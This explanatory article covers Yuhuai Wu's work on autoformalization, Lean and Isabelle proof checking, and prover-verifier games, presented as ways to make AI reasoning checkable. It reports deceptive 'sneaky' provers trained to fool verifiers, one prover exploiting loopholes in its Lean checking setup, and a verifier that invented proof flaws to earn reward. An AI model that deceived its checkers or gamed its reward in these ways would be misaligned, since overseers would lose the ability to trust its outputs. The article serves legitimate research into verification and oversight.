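# Yuhuai Wu on autoformalization and verified mathematics as a path to trustworthy AI

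## What has Yuhuai Wu argued about mathematics and checkable reasoning?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is correct. A model asked for a mathematical proof may produce two tidy pages in which one step does not follow from the step before. An untrained reader is unlikely to find the error, and a specialist may need days and still miss it. Dong Bin and other researchers at Peking University, quoted in Newswav's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old math problem without human oversight*, wrote that even experts' proofs "may contain subtle flaws" and that proofs from language models "are far less reliable".

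Yuhuai "Tony" Wu is a machine-learning researcher who has spent much of his career trying to get machines to write mathematics that a separate program can check. He co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and left it in February 2026. His public remarks on the subject are usually a few sentences long and are mostly about building machines that can reason. The further claim that checkable mathematics is a route to safe AI comes from his long-time collaborator Christian Szegedy.

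### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary language and notation, for human readers who can fill in the gaps. A formal proof leaves no gaps. Its author writes it in a computer language so exact that a program can check every step. The software in which people write and check such proofs goes by the name of proof assistant, and Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. Here is a complete formal proof in Lean that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold:

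```
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  have b : B := h.right
  exact ⟨b, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. A and B are propositions, h is the assumption that both are true, and the goal, "B and A", comes after the last single colon. The second line takes the right half of h, which is a proof of B, and names it b. The third line pairs b with the left half of h, which is a proof of A. If the pair were in the wrong order, Lean would reject the file, however persuasive the comments next to the code, because a proof of A would be where a proof of B has to go.

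Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the software, accepts or rejects each proof. Everything around it, including any AI that helps write the proof, can only make proposals. In a newsletter on how proof checkers work, Wegner describes the procedure as pattern matching. The checker compares each step with a fixed list of permitted rules and accepts the proof only if every step fits one. It does not search for anything or understand the mathematics, and Wegner calls it "a dumb but rigorous clerk". The simple checker he describes needs only one pass through the proof. Lean's kernel works on the same principle, but it must also unfold definitions and carry out computations.

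A reader can accept a checked proof without trusting its author, because the kernel applies the same rules to the text whether a person or a language model wrote it. The reader must still trust that the kernel has no bugs, that the axioms (the starting assumptions) are acceptable, and that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, a property researchers call faithfulness. The kernel cannot check faithfulness, so Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

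Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Asterisk's *Automating Math* compares a proof assistant to a "verify" button. The program checks whether your proof is correct, but you have to supply the proof.

By 2022 specialists were using proof assistants to check proofs from current research. The mathematician Peter Scholze had challenged users of these programs to verify a difficult result of his, part of which he was unsure about, and they finished in July of that year. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) recounts this and a second case from the same year. Thomas Bloom had solved a problem of Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham by showing that every set of natural numbers with positive density contains a finite subset whose reciprocals add up to 1. Within a few months he and Bhavik Mehta had verified the proof in Lean, while the paper was still under review.

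In projects like these, skilled people spent months translating mathematics into formal language, so there was little formal mathematics for a machine to learn from. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Semafor in 2023 that about 10 million lines of it existed, while Semafor put ChatGPT's training text at trillions of lines. A program that translated informal mathematics into formal statements and proofs by itself would ease both problems. Researchers call this task autoformalization, and it is the part of the field most closely associated with Wu.

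### From Toronto to xAI

Wu earned a mathematics degree from the University of New Brunswick in 2015 and a doctorate in machine learning from the University of Toronto in 2021, according to Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026). Wu names Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba as his doctoral advisers on an older version of his homepage. He also lists a postdoctoral position at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and a job on Google's N2Formal team, which Szegedy led. Wu, Szegedy and Ba were among the founders of xAI in 2023.

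At xAI, Wu ran the reasoning team, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Fortune describes Ba, not Wu, as the co-founder who led research and safety efforts. The best-known product of Wu's years at the company is Grok 3, a chatbot model that reasons at length before it answers. In *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡*, a profile for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 鹭羽 (2026) treats the model's ability to backtrack and check itself as Wu's earlier research turned into a product. That kind of checking differs greatly from checking by a proof assistant's kernel, because a chatbot reviewing its own working in ordinary language can repeat its original mistakes.

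Wu announced his departure on 9 February 2026, days after Musk's rocket company SpaceX had said it would buy xAI. Szegedy had already gone. Wu gave no reason and no detailed plans, according to the Reuters reporters Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, in *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus*. He wrote only that it was time for his next chapter and that a small team equipped with AI could "move mountains and redefine what's possible". Six months later, in mid-August, 鹭羽 reported that there was still no news of a new company. (The line "I am now at a stealth startup" on his older homepage is not a clue. It dates from 2023, when xAI was getting started.)

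### What Wu has said

Wu stated his programme most compactly on his older homepage, where he wrote that his main interest was "building machines that can reason" and that he had chosen mathematics "as a starting point", with the aim of "creating an automated mathematician". The automated mathematician was therefore a first instance of a more general goal. He did not explain on that page why mathematics should come first, or how skill at it would carry over to other subjects. On a later version, from his time at xAI, he kept the sentence about machines that can reason but dropped the one about the automated mathematician. The edit alone is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

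In May 2022 Wu and his co-authors released their first paper on autoformalization with language models. In early July he presented Minerva on the chat forum of the Lean community, which works on formal proof. Minerva, built at Google, solved problems step by step in natural language rather than formal proofs. Wu (2022) reported in *Minerva* that the system got 51 per cent of the problems right on MATH, a collection of competition questions, a level that forecasters had expected in 2025. It scored 65 per cent on Poland's national mathematics exam, above the national average, and 82 per cent on the British exam for sixteen-year-olds. It scored about 30 per cent on undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry and economics.

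These scores were striking for 2022, but 51 per cent still meant that nearly half of the answers were wrong, and Minerva wrote its wrong solutions in the same assured prose as its right ones. Even a correct final answer did not guarantee that the steps leading to it were valid, and the system had no equivalent of the kernel to check them.

Wu argued for the formal approach in a talk on 15 February 2023, at a workshop on machine-assisted proofs at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. In the abstract of the talk, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu (2023) said that a successful system could advance "formal verification, program synthesis, and artificial intelligence". Formal verification uses proof to establish that software or hardware meets its specification. Program synthesis automatically generates programs from such specifications. In both fields,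 somebody first has to turn a loosely worded requirement into an exact one, which is the same translation problem that autoformalization poses in mathematics. Wu did not explain in the abstract how autoformalization would advance AI, the field that matters most for the question of trust. He did say that autoformalization had "seemed elusive for a long time" and that language models offered new prospects of achieving it.

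In his best-known remark, Wu told The New York Times that he wanted to use machine learning to "solve mathematics". According to Semafor's paraphrase of July 2023, he meant an AI that could work out theorems on its own. The remark is his least informative on checkable reasoning because it describes only a capability. A machine could in principle solve a great deal of mathematics and still leave people unable to tell which of its solutions were right.

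Wu came closest to speaking about trust at the public launch of xAI, an audio event on Twitter on 14 July 2023. Szegedy, who spoke before him, said he had spent seven years trying to create an AI as good at mathematics as any human, because high-level mathematical reasoning would show that a system was "really understanding things" and would later help with programming and physics. Wu said his own dream was to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics with AI. When another speaker, apparently Musk, encouraged the founders to brag a little, Wu mentioned Minerva's exam results and his work on converting natural-language mathematics into formalized mathematics. According to the transcript on Readwise, he said this conversion gives you "a very grounding of the facts and reasoning". He added that xAI was pursuing "almost a hybrid approach of these two".

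The wording may not be exact, because software made the transcript and seems to have dropped a word after "very". The transcript has no speaker labels, so the remark is attributed to Wu because the speaker had introduced himself as Tony a moment earlier and Ba came next. The remark was an aside, and xAI's own summary of the event, which a forum user reposted in the thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, does not include it.

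The sentence still has a recognizable meaning. A formal proof grounds facts because each theorem it relies on must already have a checked proof or be an explicit assumption, and it grounds reasoning because the kernel checks every inference. The hybrid also makes sense. An informal model can draw on the huge body of mathematics written in ordinary language and suggest how to attack a problem, but it can't reliably detect its own errors. A formal system can detect errors in proofs written in its own language, but it has far less material to learn from. Wu did not say at the launch how xAI would combine the two, though in late 2022 he had co-written a paper on one method, which used informal proofs to guide a search for formal ones.

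Other groups have since built systems on this plan. Dong's group combined two programs, Rethlas and Archon. Rethlas reasons in natural language and uses a theorem search engine to help find a promising strategy. Archon then turns the candidate proof into a Lean project. Peking University reports that the pair settled Anderson's conjecture, in algebra, within 80 hours of running time and without mathematical judgement from the human operator, although the work went faster when a mathematician guided Archon. Dong's group said it combined the programs because informal proofs are unreliable. Wu's remark about grounding suggests the same reason, but he never stated it explicitly.

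### Szegedy's argument from safety

Szegedy, who by September 2025 was chief scientist of the company Morph Labs, has gone further and argued for "verifiable superintelligence" on a podcast. The summary on the episode's page, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), contrasts the informal reasoning of today's language models, "prone to errors and subversion", with the provably correct reasoning that formal systems allow. According to the summary, Szegedy concludes that formal reasoning offers a robust path towards AI safety and yields the high-quality, verifiable data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized domains. The wording is the programme's, so it gives only the outline of his argument.

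The word "subversion" makes this an argument about safety. If a model is only making mistakes, people can catch many of them by asking it several times or having an expert read the result. These checks are weaker if the model, or someone who has tampered with it, is trying to mislead, because a deceptive argument will be built to pass them. It is harder to get such an argument past a kernel, because plausibility doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. Musk said at the launch that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, an approach that depends on the AI's goals. Szegedy's is meant to work even if nobody knows those goals, at least for questions that people can state formally.

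The second conclusion is in some tension with the first. If checked proofs are good training data, then formal mathematics can make AI more capable as well as check its reasoning, and that capability could be used in areas where no kernel can check the reasoning. The summary presents both the capability and the checking as benefits.

Wu has publicly agreed with part of this argument. He too wants an AI that excels at mathematics, and he thinks formalization gives reasoning a basis that informal text lacks. He has been vaguer about training data. In 2023 he said that autoformalization could advance AI, which is compatible with Szegedy's claim but weaker. He and three co-authors also wrote a 2021 paper on training models to give checkable answers, so its arguments are not his alone. In the remarks quoted here, he does not mention subversion or describe formal proof as a path to AI safety.

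In June 2022, Wu gave a talk at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group whose purpose is to make AI systems safe and beneficial. His older homepage lists the talk without a title, link or abstract, so it is unclear whether he discussed safety.

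## How does autoformalization make a model's reasoning checkable?

Between 2022 and 2024 Wu co-wrote three papers that together form one method. In the first, a language model translates problems into formal statements. In the second, it turns informal proofs into outlines of formal ones. The third uses both techniques to decide which of a model's answers to keep. The models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method and still struggle with its weak point, the translation.

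### Translating problems and training a prover

In May 2022 Wu and six co-authors, Szegedy among them, released the paper whose title Wu later reused for his Los Angeles talk. They did not train a translator. They gave two existing models, OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM, a prompt containing a few problems in English, each followed by its Isabelle translation, and then a new problem to translate. A formal statement has to assert something, so where a problem asked a question the researchers appended the answer. One problem says that when the girls at a school line up in rows of eight, seven are left over, and asks how many would be left over in rows of four. Given the answer 3, PaLM wrote:

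```
fixes n::nat
assumes "n mod 8 = 7"
shows "n mod 4 = 3"
```

Here n is the number of girls, and "n mod 8" is the remainder after dividing n by 8. The translation is perfect, which surprised the researchers because the models had been trained on so little Isabelle. One of the largest libraries of formal mathematics was 180 megabytes, less than 0.18 per cent of Codex's training data, and almost none of it was paired with English.

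The researchers then read Codex's translations of 150 competition problems and judged 38 of them, or 25.3 per cent, to be perfect. Codex's most common error was failing to match an ordinary phrase to the right formal definition. For example, it translated a problem about a linear function by writing `linear f` without defining `linear`.

A translator that is wrong three times in four is no use for checking answers, but it can still supply training material. Codex turned 3,908 competition problems into 3,363 statements that Isabelle could at least parse. An existing prover called Thor tried to prove them, with Isabelle checking each attempt, and succeeded on 782. The researchers added those proofs to Thor's training data, retrained it and set it to work on the same statements again, and this time it proved 1,011. They measured the effect on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems that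 people had stated formally. Thor's score on the test half rose from 29.9 per cent to 34.0 after one round and 35.2 after two. (The paper's abstract starts from 29.6 per cent, which was a different system's earlier record.)

The loop can tolerate bad translations because a prover can learn from a valid proof even if the statement it proves was mistranslated.

In this loop, a better prover finds more proofs, which improve the prover further, and informal mathematics would supply new statements for a long time. Wu and his co-authors hoped that improved versions of the method would start a "positive feedback loop" between formalization and formal reasoning that could reach human level in both, an idea they took from Szegedy. They also wrote that autoformalization could "ground machine learning systems", which is close to what Wu said at xAI's launch fourteen months later.

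Their experiment was a modest test of that hope. Codex stayed the same throughout, so only the prover improved, gaining 4.1 points in the first round and 1.2 in the second.

### From an informal proof to a formal one

Thor had to find proofs without any hint of how a person would approach them. In October 2022, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues used informal proofs as a guide in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Wu directed the project with Guillaume Lample of Meta.

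Because informal proofs skip steps, Jiang and colleagues had Codex write only an outline that stated the informal proof's main claims in formal language and left a gap for each one's justification. An automatic prover then tried to fill the gaps, and Isabelle checked the result. The attempt failed if any gap remained.

One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the claim follows. The outline states each of these steps as a separate claim in Isabelle, so the prover only has to prove several small pieces of algebra, without having to find the right square to start from.

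On the miniF2F test problems, the automatic prover scored 20.9 per cent without outlines. It scored 39.3 per cent with outlines based on human proofs and 38.9 per cent with outlines based on proofs written by Minerva. When Codex wrote outlines without an informal proof, the prover scored 34.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from breaking up the problem and less from the informal proof.

But many of Minerva's proofs were wrong. Jiang and colleagues read 50 that had led to a successful formal proof and found flaws in 21, 5 of them nonsense. In 13 of the 21 cases, the automatic prover had made little use of the draft. In the other 8, Codex had dropped or repaired the faulty steps while writing the outline, which the researchers took as evidence of "some understanding" of the mathematics. These repairs help someone who wants a theorem proved, but they are a serious problem for someone who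 wants to know whether a model reasoned correctly, because the kernel has accepted an argument that the model never made.

### Checking answers instead of counting votes

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* used formal statements that people had already written, but someone asking a chatbot a question has only the question. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), including Wu and Szegedy, addressed this harder case. Of the three papers, this one comes closest to the claim about trust.

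The usual way to get a more reliable answer at the time was majority voting. You ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This fails whenever the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the problem right. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from Minerva and put each through a check:

1. A model translates the problem, together with the solution's final answer, into a formal statement.
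2. A model turns the solution into a formal outline with gaps.
3. Isabelle's automatic provers try to fill the gaps and prove the statement.

The system made ten attempts to verify each solution and kept the solution if any attempt succeeded. It then chose the most common answer among the solutions it had kept. If it had kept none, it took an ordinary vote among all the solutions.

Here is an invented example, in Lean rather than Isabelle. A cyclist rides 12 kilometres to a village at 12 kilometres an hour and rides back at 6. What is her average speed for the whole trip? Suppose a model produces seven solutions. Four of them average the two speeds and answer 9, two answer 8, and one answers 12. The vote goes to 9. A faithful translation of a solution that answers 8 looks like this, with its proof:

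```
example (t v : ℝ) (ht : t = 12/12 + 12/6) (hv : v = 24/t) : v = 8 := by
  rw [hv, ht]
  norm_num
```

The total time t is one hour out plus two hours back, and the average speed v is 24 kilometres divided by t. The last two lines substitute these values and do the arithmetic, and Lean accepts the proof because 24/3 is 8. For the other solutions, the statement would end in `v = 9` or `v = 12`, which no prover can prove. Only the two solutions that answer 8 remain, so the system answers 8.

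Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two sets of school arithmetic problems, GSM8K and MultiArith, and on three categories of the MATH competition questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | One solution | Majority vote | Checked, Minerva translating | Checked, GPT-3.5 translating statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| Number theory | 12.2 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
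| Algebra | 33.3 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| Prealgebra | 34.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| MultiArith | 85.7 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Average | 42.8 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 68.2 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 12 points on GSM8K required a second model, GPT-3.5, to write the formal statements. With Minerva alone, the gain was 4.2 points, and in algebra it was only 1 point. These scores also combine checked answers with answers from the fallback vote, which no proof supports, so a user deciding whether to trust an answer would want to know which kind it is.

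The method also checked answers more than reasoning. When the researchers left out the formal outlines and had the automatic provers work from the formal statements alone, scores in the three MATH categories fell by between 0.7 and 2.7 points. Once a school problem has a correct formal statement, its proof is often so short that the model's solution hardly matters. The later paper *Safe* (2025) targets the reasoning itself by translating individual steps into Lean. If a model rearranges an inequality, for instance, the original inequality becomes the assumption and the rearranged one becomes the statement to prove.

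### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the translator in the cyclist example makes the same mistake as the four wrong solutions and defines v as (12 + 6)/2. Then `v = 9` has a valid proof, and the kernel will accept it. The main objection to the method is that a language model writes the statement as well as the proof, and the kernel cannot check whether the statement is faithful to the original problem.

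The mistake can be much harder to see than that. Lean accepts both of these lines:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℤ) - 3 = -1 := by norm_num
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0, and subtracting one of them from another must give a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Suppose the temperature is 2 degrees and falls by 3, and a model answers that it is now 0. This wrong answer passes the check if the translator has declared temperatures to be natural numbers instead of integers (ℤ), which include the negatives. Isabelle follows the same convention, and Zhou and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method. In their example, 1 − 2 + 3 comes out as 3 instead of 2.

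Translators can also produce assumptions that contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every answer to such a problem will pass.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found in *FaithformBench* that translators lean systematically towards statements that can be proved, which is a more serious problem than occasional mistranslation. They took 12,784 correct reasoning steps, had a model alter each one to make it wrong, and gave both versions to eight translators. An automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be false, yet the translators often turned wrong steps into true statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

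In one case, the researchers took a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 to a 51. The translator Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but it declared x a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption could never hold and the false conclusion followed from it.

Among the four translators trained specially for the task, those that translated correct steps best were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training them to produce provable Lean. The four general-purpose models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, repaired wrong steps considerably less often. Jiang and colleagues had welcomed this kind of repair in 2022. It helps a system built to prove theorems, but it hides the errors that a checking system is meant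 to find.

### Catching unfaithful translations

Zhou and colleagues used two filters. The first replaces the conclusion of a formal statement with "False" and runs the automatic prover. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions must contradict one another, and the system discards the statement. The second prompts the language model to judge whether the translation is faithful. Removing either filter lowered scores in the MATH categories by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

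Another approach is to translate the same problem several times and compare the results. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Yifan Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of multiplying the recurring decimal 0.666… by 6. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the decimal correctly as 2/3 twice, and wrongly as 0.66 and 0.6666 once each. Automatic provers can show that the two correct versions are logically equivalent, so these form the largest group and get the highest score. This is majority voting again, applied to translations, and it too fails if the model keeps repeating one mistake.

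Li and colleagues combined equivalence testing with back-translation, in which a model turns the formal statement back into English and a program measures how close the result is to the original. Back-translation can catch errors that equivalence tests miss. For example, "4 = 4" is logically equivalent to the correct translation of the decimal problem, but its English version is clearly different from the original question.

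The remaining option is for a person to read the formal statement. This saves much of the work, because the reader can ignore the proof, however long it is, and study only the statement and the definitions it uses. But people also miss errors. In 2026 researchers published *Ground False*, an audit of 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate problems. They judged 204 (56 per cent) unfaithful, and 104 of those were mathematically false.

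One error in ProofNet shows why reviewers overlook mistakes in formalization. A textbook theorem covers vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, but the formal version covers only the complex case. The convention that includes both cases is explained earlier in the textbook, so a reviewer who compared only the two statements would see nothing wrong.

### How faithful are translations now?

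miniF2F has the same trouble. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), the formal and informal versions differed in more than half of its problems. The researchers also ran the full task, in which a system reads a problem in ordinary language, formalizes it and proves it, and gets credit only if the proof matches the original problem. The best combination of models managed about 36 per cent. The best reported scores for the separate stages were 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, which would give about 67 per cent if the two were independent. The researchers trace much of the shortfall to the mismatched statements.

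Translation has improved much since then. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled in Lean, which shows that it is well-formed, and if two language models both judged it faithful. One agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and use Lean's error messages to correct its work. Of its 227 translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent were also judged faithful. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but were judged unfaithful, and confirmed 54 as real errors.

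Newer models did far better without any tools. As the only judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, against 21 per cent of its own under the same conditions. A closer review of another 54 translations by the newer models, which had compiled but been rejected, found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own translations, although the procedure had matched human reviewers well on earlier cases. It seems likely that the best current models rarely mistranslate a textbook statement.

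Recognizing a bad translation is harder for models. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts mark every defect in 460 translations, then asked eight models to find the defects. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but it found every defect in only 34.3 per cent of the defective translations. Most uses don't require finding every defect, since one is enough to reject a translation. More worryingly, when the researchers withheld surrounding text that was needed to judge whether some translations were faithful, Astra recognized only 28.2 per cent of these cases as impossible to decide.

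Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, get better results by adding mechanical tests to the models' judgement. They evaluate formulas at sample points to see whether the numbers agree, and they check finished proofs for empty theorems. One of their own translations, from a handbook of mathematical functions, concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The handbook lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version listed them in order of their real parts. No complete list of the zeros can satisfy that condition, so the theorem was empty. Its proof still compiled, and every model-based check accepted the statement. Mei and Douglas caught the error when they replaced the conclusion with an arbitrary one and the proof still worked.

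Across three test sets, between 1.9 and 9.2 per cent of the statements that passed all the checks were wrong, compared with 4.4 to 15.7 per cent of those that passed when GPT-5.5 judged alone. These figures should be lower with a good translator, because the test sets contained many bad translations. The combined checks also flagged between 14.7 and 45.1 per cent of the correct statements, which a person or another model then has to review.

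## How can an answer be checked when there is no formal proof?

Most questions that people put to AI systems have no formal statement, so a kernel cannot check the answers. Wu had studied this case nine months before his first paper on autoformalization with language models. With his doctoral adviser Roger Grosse and two other Toronto researchers, he asked whether a weak AI system could learn to check the answers of a stronger, untrusted one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021), the resulting paper, addresses AI safety more directly than any of Wu's recorded remarks. The paper calls the checking of powerful but possibly adversarial systems "a top objective of the AI Safety community". The four researchers hope their methods will help people "safely interact with powerful machine learning systems that cannot be trusted". Nothing shows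 which of the four wrote these passages.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

Two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, play the game. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question but is too limited to do so reliably alone. The prover can see or compute more, and it sends the verifier a message. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, but it rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that is wrong, so the prover helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and works against it when the true answer is no.

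Anil and colleagues took their standard of success from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that 8,051 is divisible by some number other than 1 and itself. Finding a divisor takes some searching, but if the prover sends 83, the verifier only has to divide, and gets exactly 97. For 8,053, no message will work, because it is prime. In this example a person has supplied the rule of checking by division, but in the game the verifier has to learn its rule by playing.

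### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether the verifier learns a good rule depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues show why with a toy problem. The verifier must decide whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, but it sees only a message from the prover. The prover sees the digit and can send either that digit or a blank, so it can't lie outright.

If the verifier commits first, its best rule is to accept "1" and reject everything else. The prover can then gain acceptance only by sending "1" when the digit is 1. When the digit is 0, the verifier will reject any message the prover sends, so its answers are always correct.

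When the prover commits first and the verifier adapts, the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing. The researchers call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of swamping people with disinformation. It arises because the prover's penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If the prover reveals the digit, the verifier learns to answer with certainty, so whenever the digit is 0, p is 0 and the penalty is infinite. If the prover always sends the blank, the verifier can do no better than p = 1/2, and the penalty is only 1.

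The game also fails if the verifier sees the question before it chooses its rule. It can then adopt "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct for that question, and never learn to check answers. If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, before the question appears, the good outcome is stable, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send informative ones.

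In two of the eight possible orders of play, the verifier commits before the prover moves and before the question appears. For these two, Anil and colleagues proved that any equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, gives a complete and sound rule. The proof assumes that the verifier can learn such a rule, and it covers only exact equilibria, which are hard to reach when training neural networks.

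### Pointing at a plus sign

In the paper's main experiment, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels across. The verifier must classify the plus as blue or not, but it can access only part of the image. The prover receives the whole image, and its goal is always to make the verifier answer "blue". It sends a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into locations to inspect.

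At first the numbers mean nothing. During training, the two networks settled on a code for positions, which nobody had programmed. When the plus was blue, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and said yes. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and said no. An invented pair of patches shows what the verifier has to tell apart (B is blue, r is red):

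```
blue plus     decoy
r B r         r B r
B B B         B B r
r B r         r B r
```

A verifier could reach high accuracy during training without really checking, because the prover's messages might contain an accidental pattern that reveals the true answer. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further against it and by adjusting the messages directly to push it towards answering yes.

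The frozen verifier still accepted every blue plus. It rejected every red one under the first attack and 99 per cent under the second. For comparison, the researchers trained another verifier with a cooperative prover, whose reward was for helping it to the right answer. Under attack, that verifier accepted everything. (The paper's table labels these rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of zero. The captions call them specificity, the share of false cases rejected, which fits.)

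These are best-case figures. The researchers reported the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the verifier held up best. Its performance fluctuated throughout. They also acknowledge that the verifier might accept some false proofs that their attacks did not find.

### A learned rule and a fixed one

Anil and colleagues do not mention proof assistants, so the following comparison is an interpretation, not Wu's own claim. A proof assistant's kernel is a verifier that commits first, because its developers set the rules before anyone states the theorem, and a prover can only look for a proof that satisfies them. In both cases, people can safely use a prover they don't trust, as long as the question is narrow enough for the verifier to decide.

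The kernel's rules, however, are fixed and open to inspection, while a trained verifier applies whatever rule the network learned. Failed attempts to fool the verifier raise confidence in it but can't show that no attempt would succeed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, recommends the kernel for this reason, as a source of verification that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". The software around a kernel still needs care. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model exploited loopholes in the set-up around its Lean checks during training.

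A trained verifier has the advantage of working from the question as asked, so an error in translating it into formal language can't affect the result. The risk is instead that its verdict is wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a middle course, "self-proving models", which learn to convince a fixed verifier that people have specified by hand. The verifier must be sound against every prover, and training affects only how often the model convinces it.

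### From images to school mathematics

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried the game on language models, using models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. One model played two provers, depending on its prompt. Both earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but the "helpful" prover's solutions had to be correct and the "sneaky" prover's had to be wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest deceptive ones, so earlier deceptions stopped working.

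The deceptions became subtler. An early sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later problem has two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution is clear and orderly, except that it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

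The verifiers also became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against them, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the tests ran. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes.

The researchers then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and many more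 of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. That evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments.

The helpful prover's solutions became clearer, but its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report scores of about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for training on correctness alone. They avoid the loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form, keeping the same answer. With small models, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the rewritten solutions 56.9, while Kim and Lee's version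 of the 2024 method scored 22.3. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution also may not show how the first model reached its answer, much as Codex's outlines could repair an argument that Minerva had got wrong.

### Verifiers that read informal proofs

The OpenAI researchers could tell which solutions were wrong because they knew the answers. A proof usually has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so training a proof verifier requires another source of labels.

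For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the scores and list each proof's faults. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real. After they added that model's ratings to the reward, its average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

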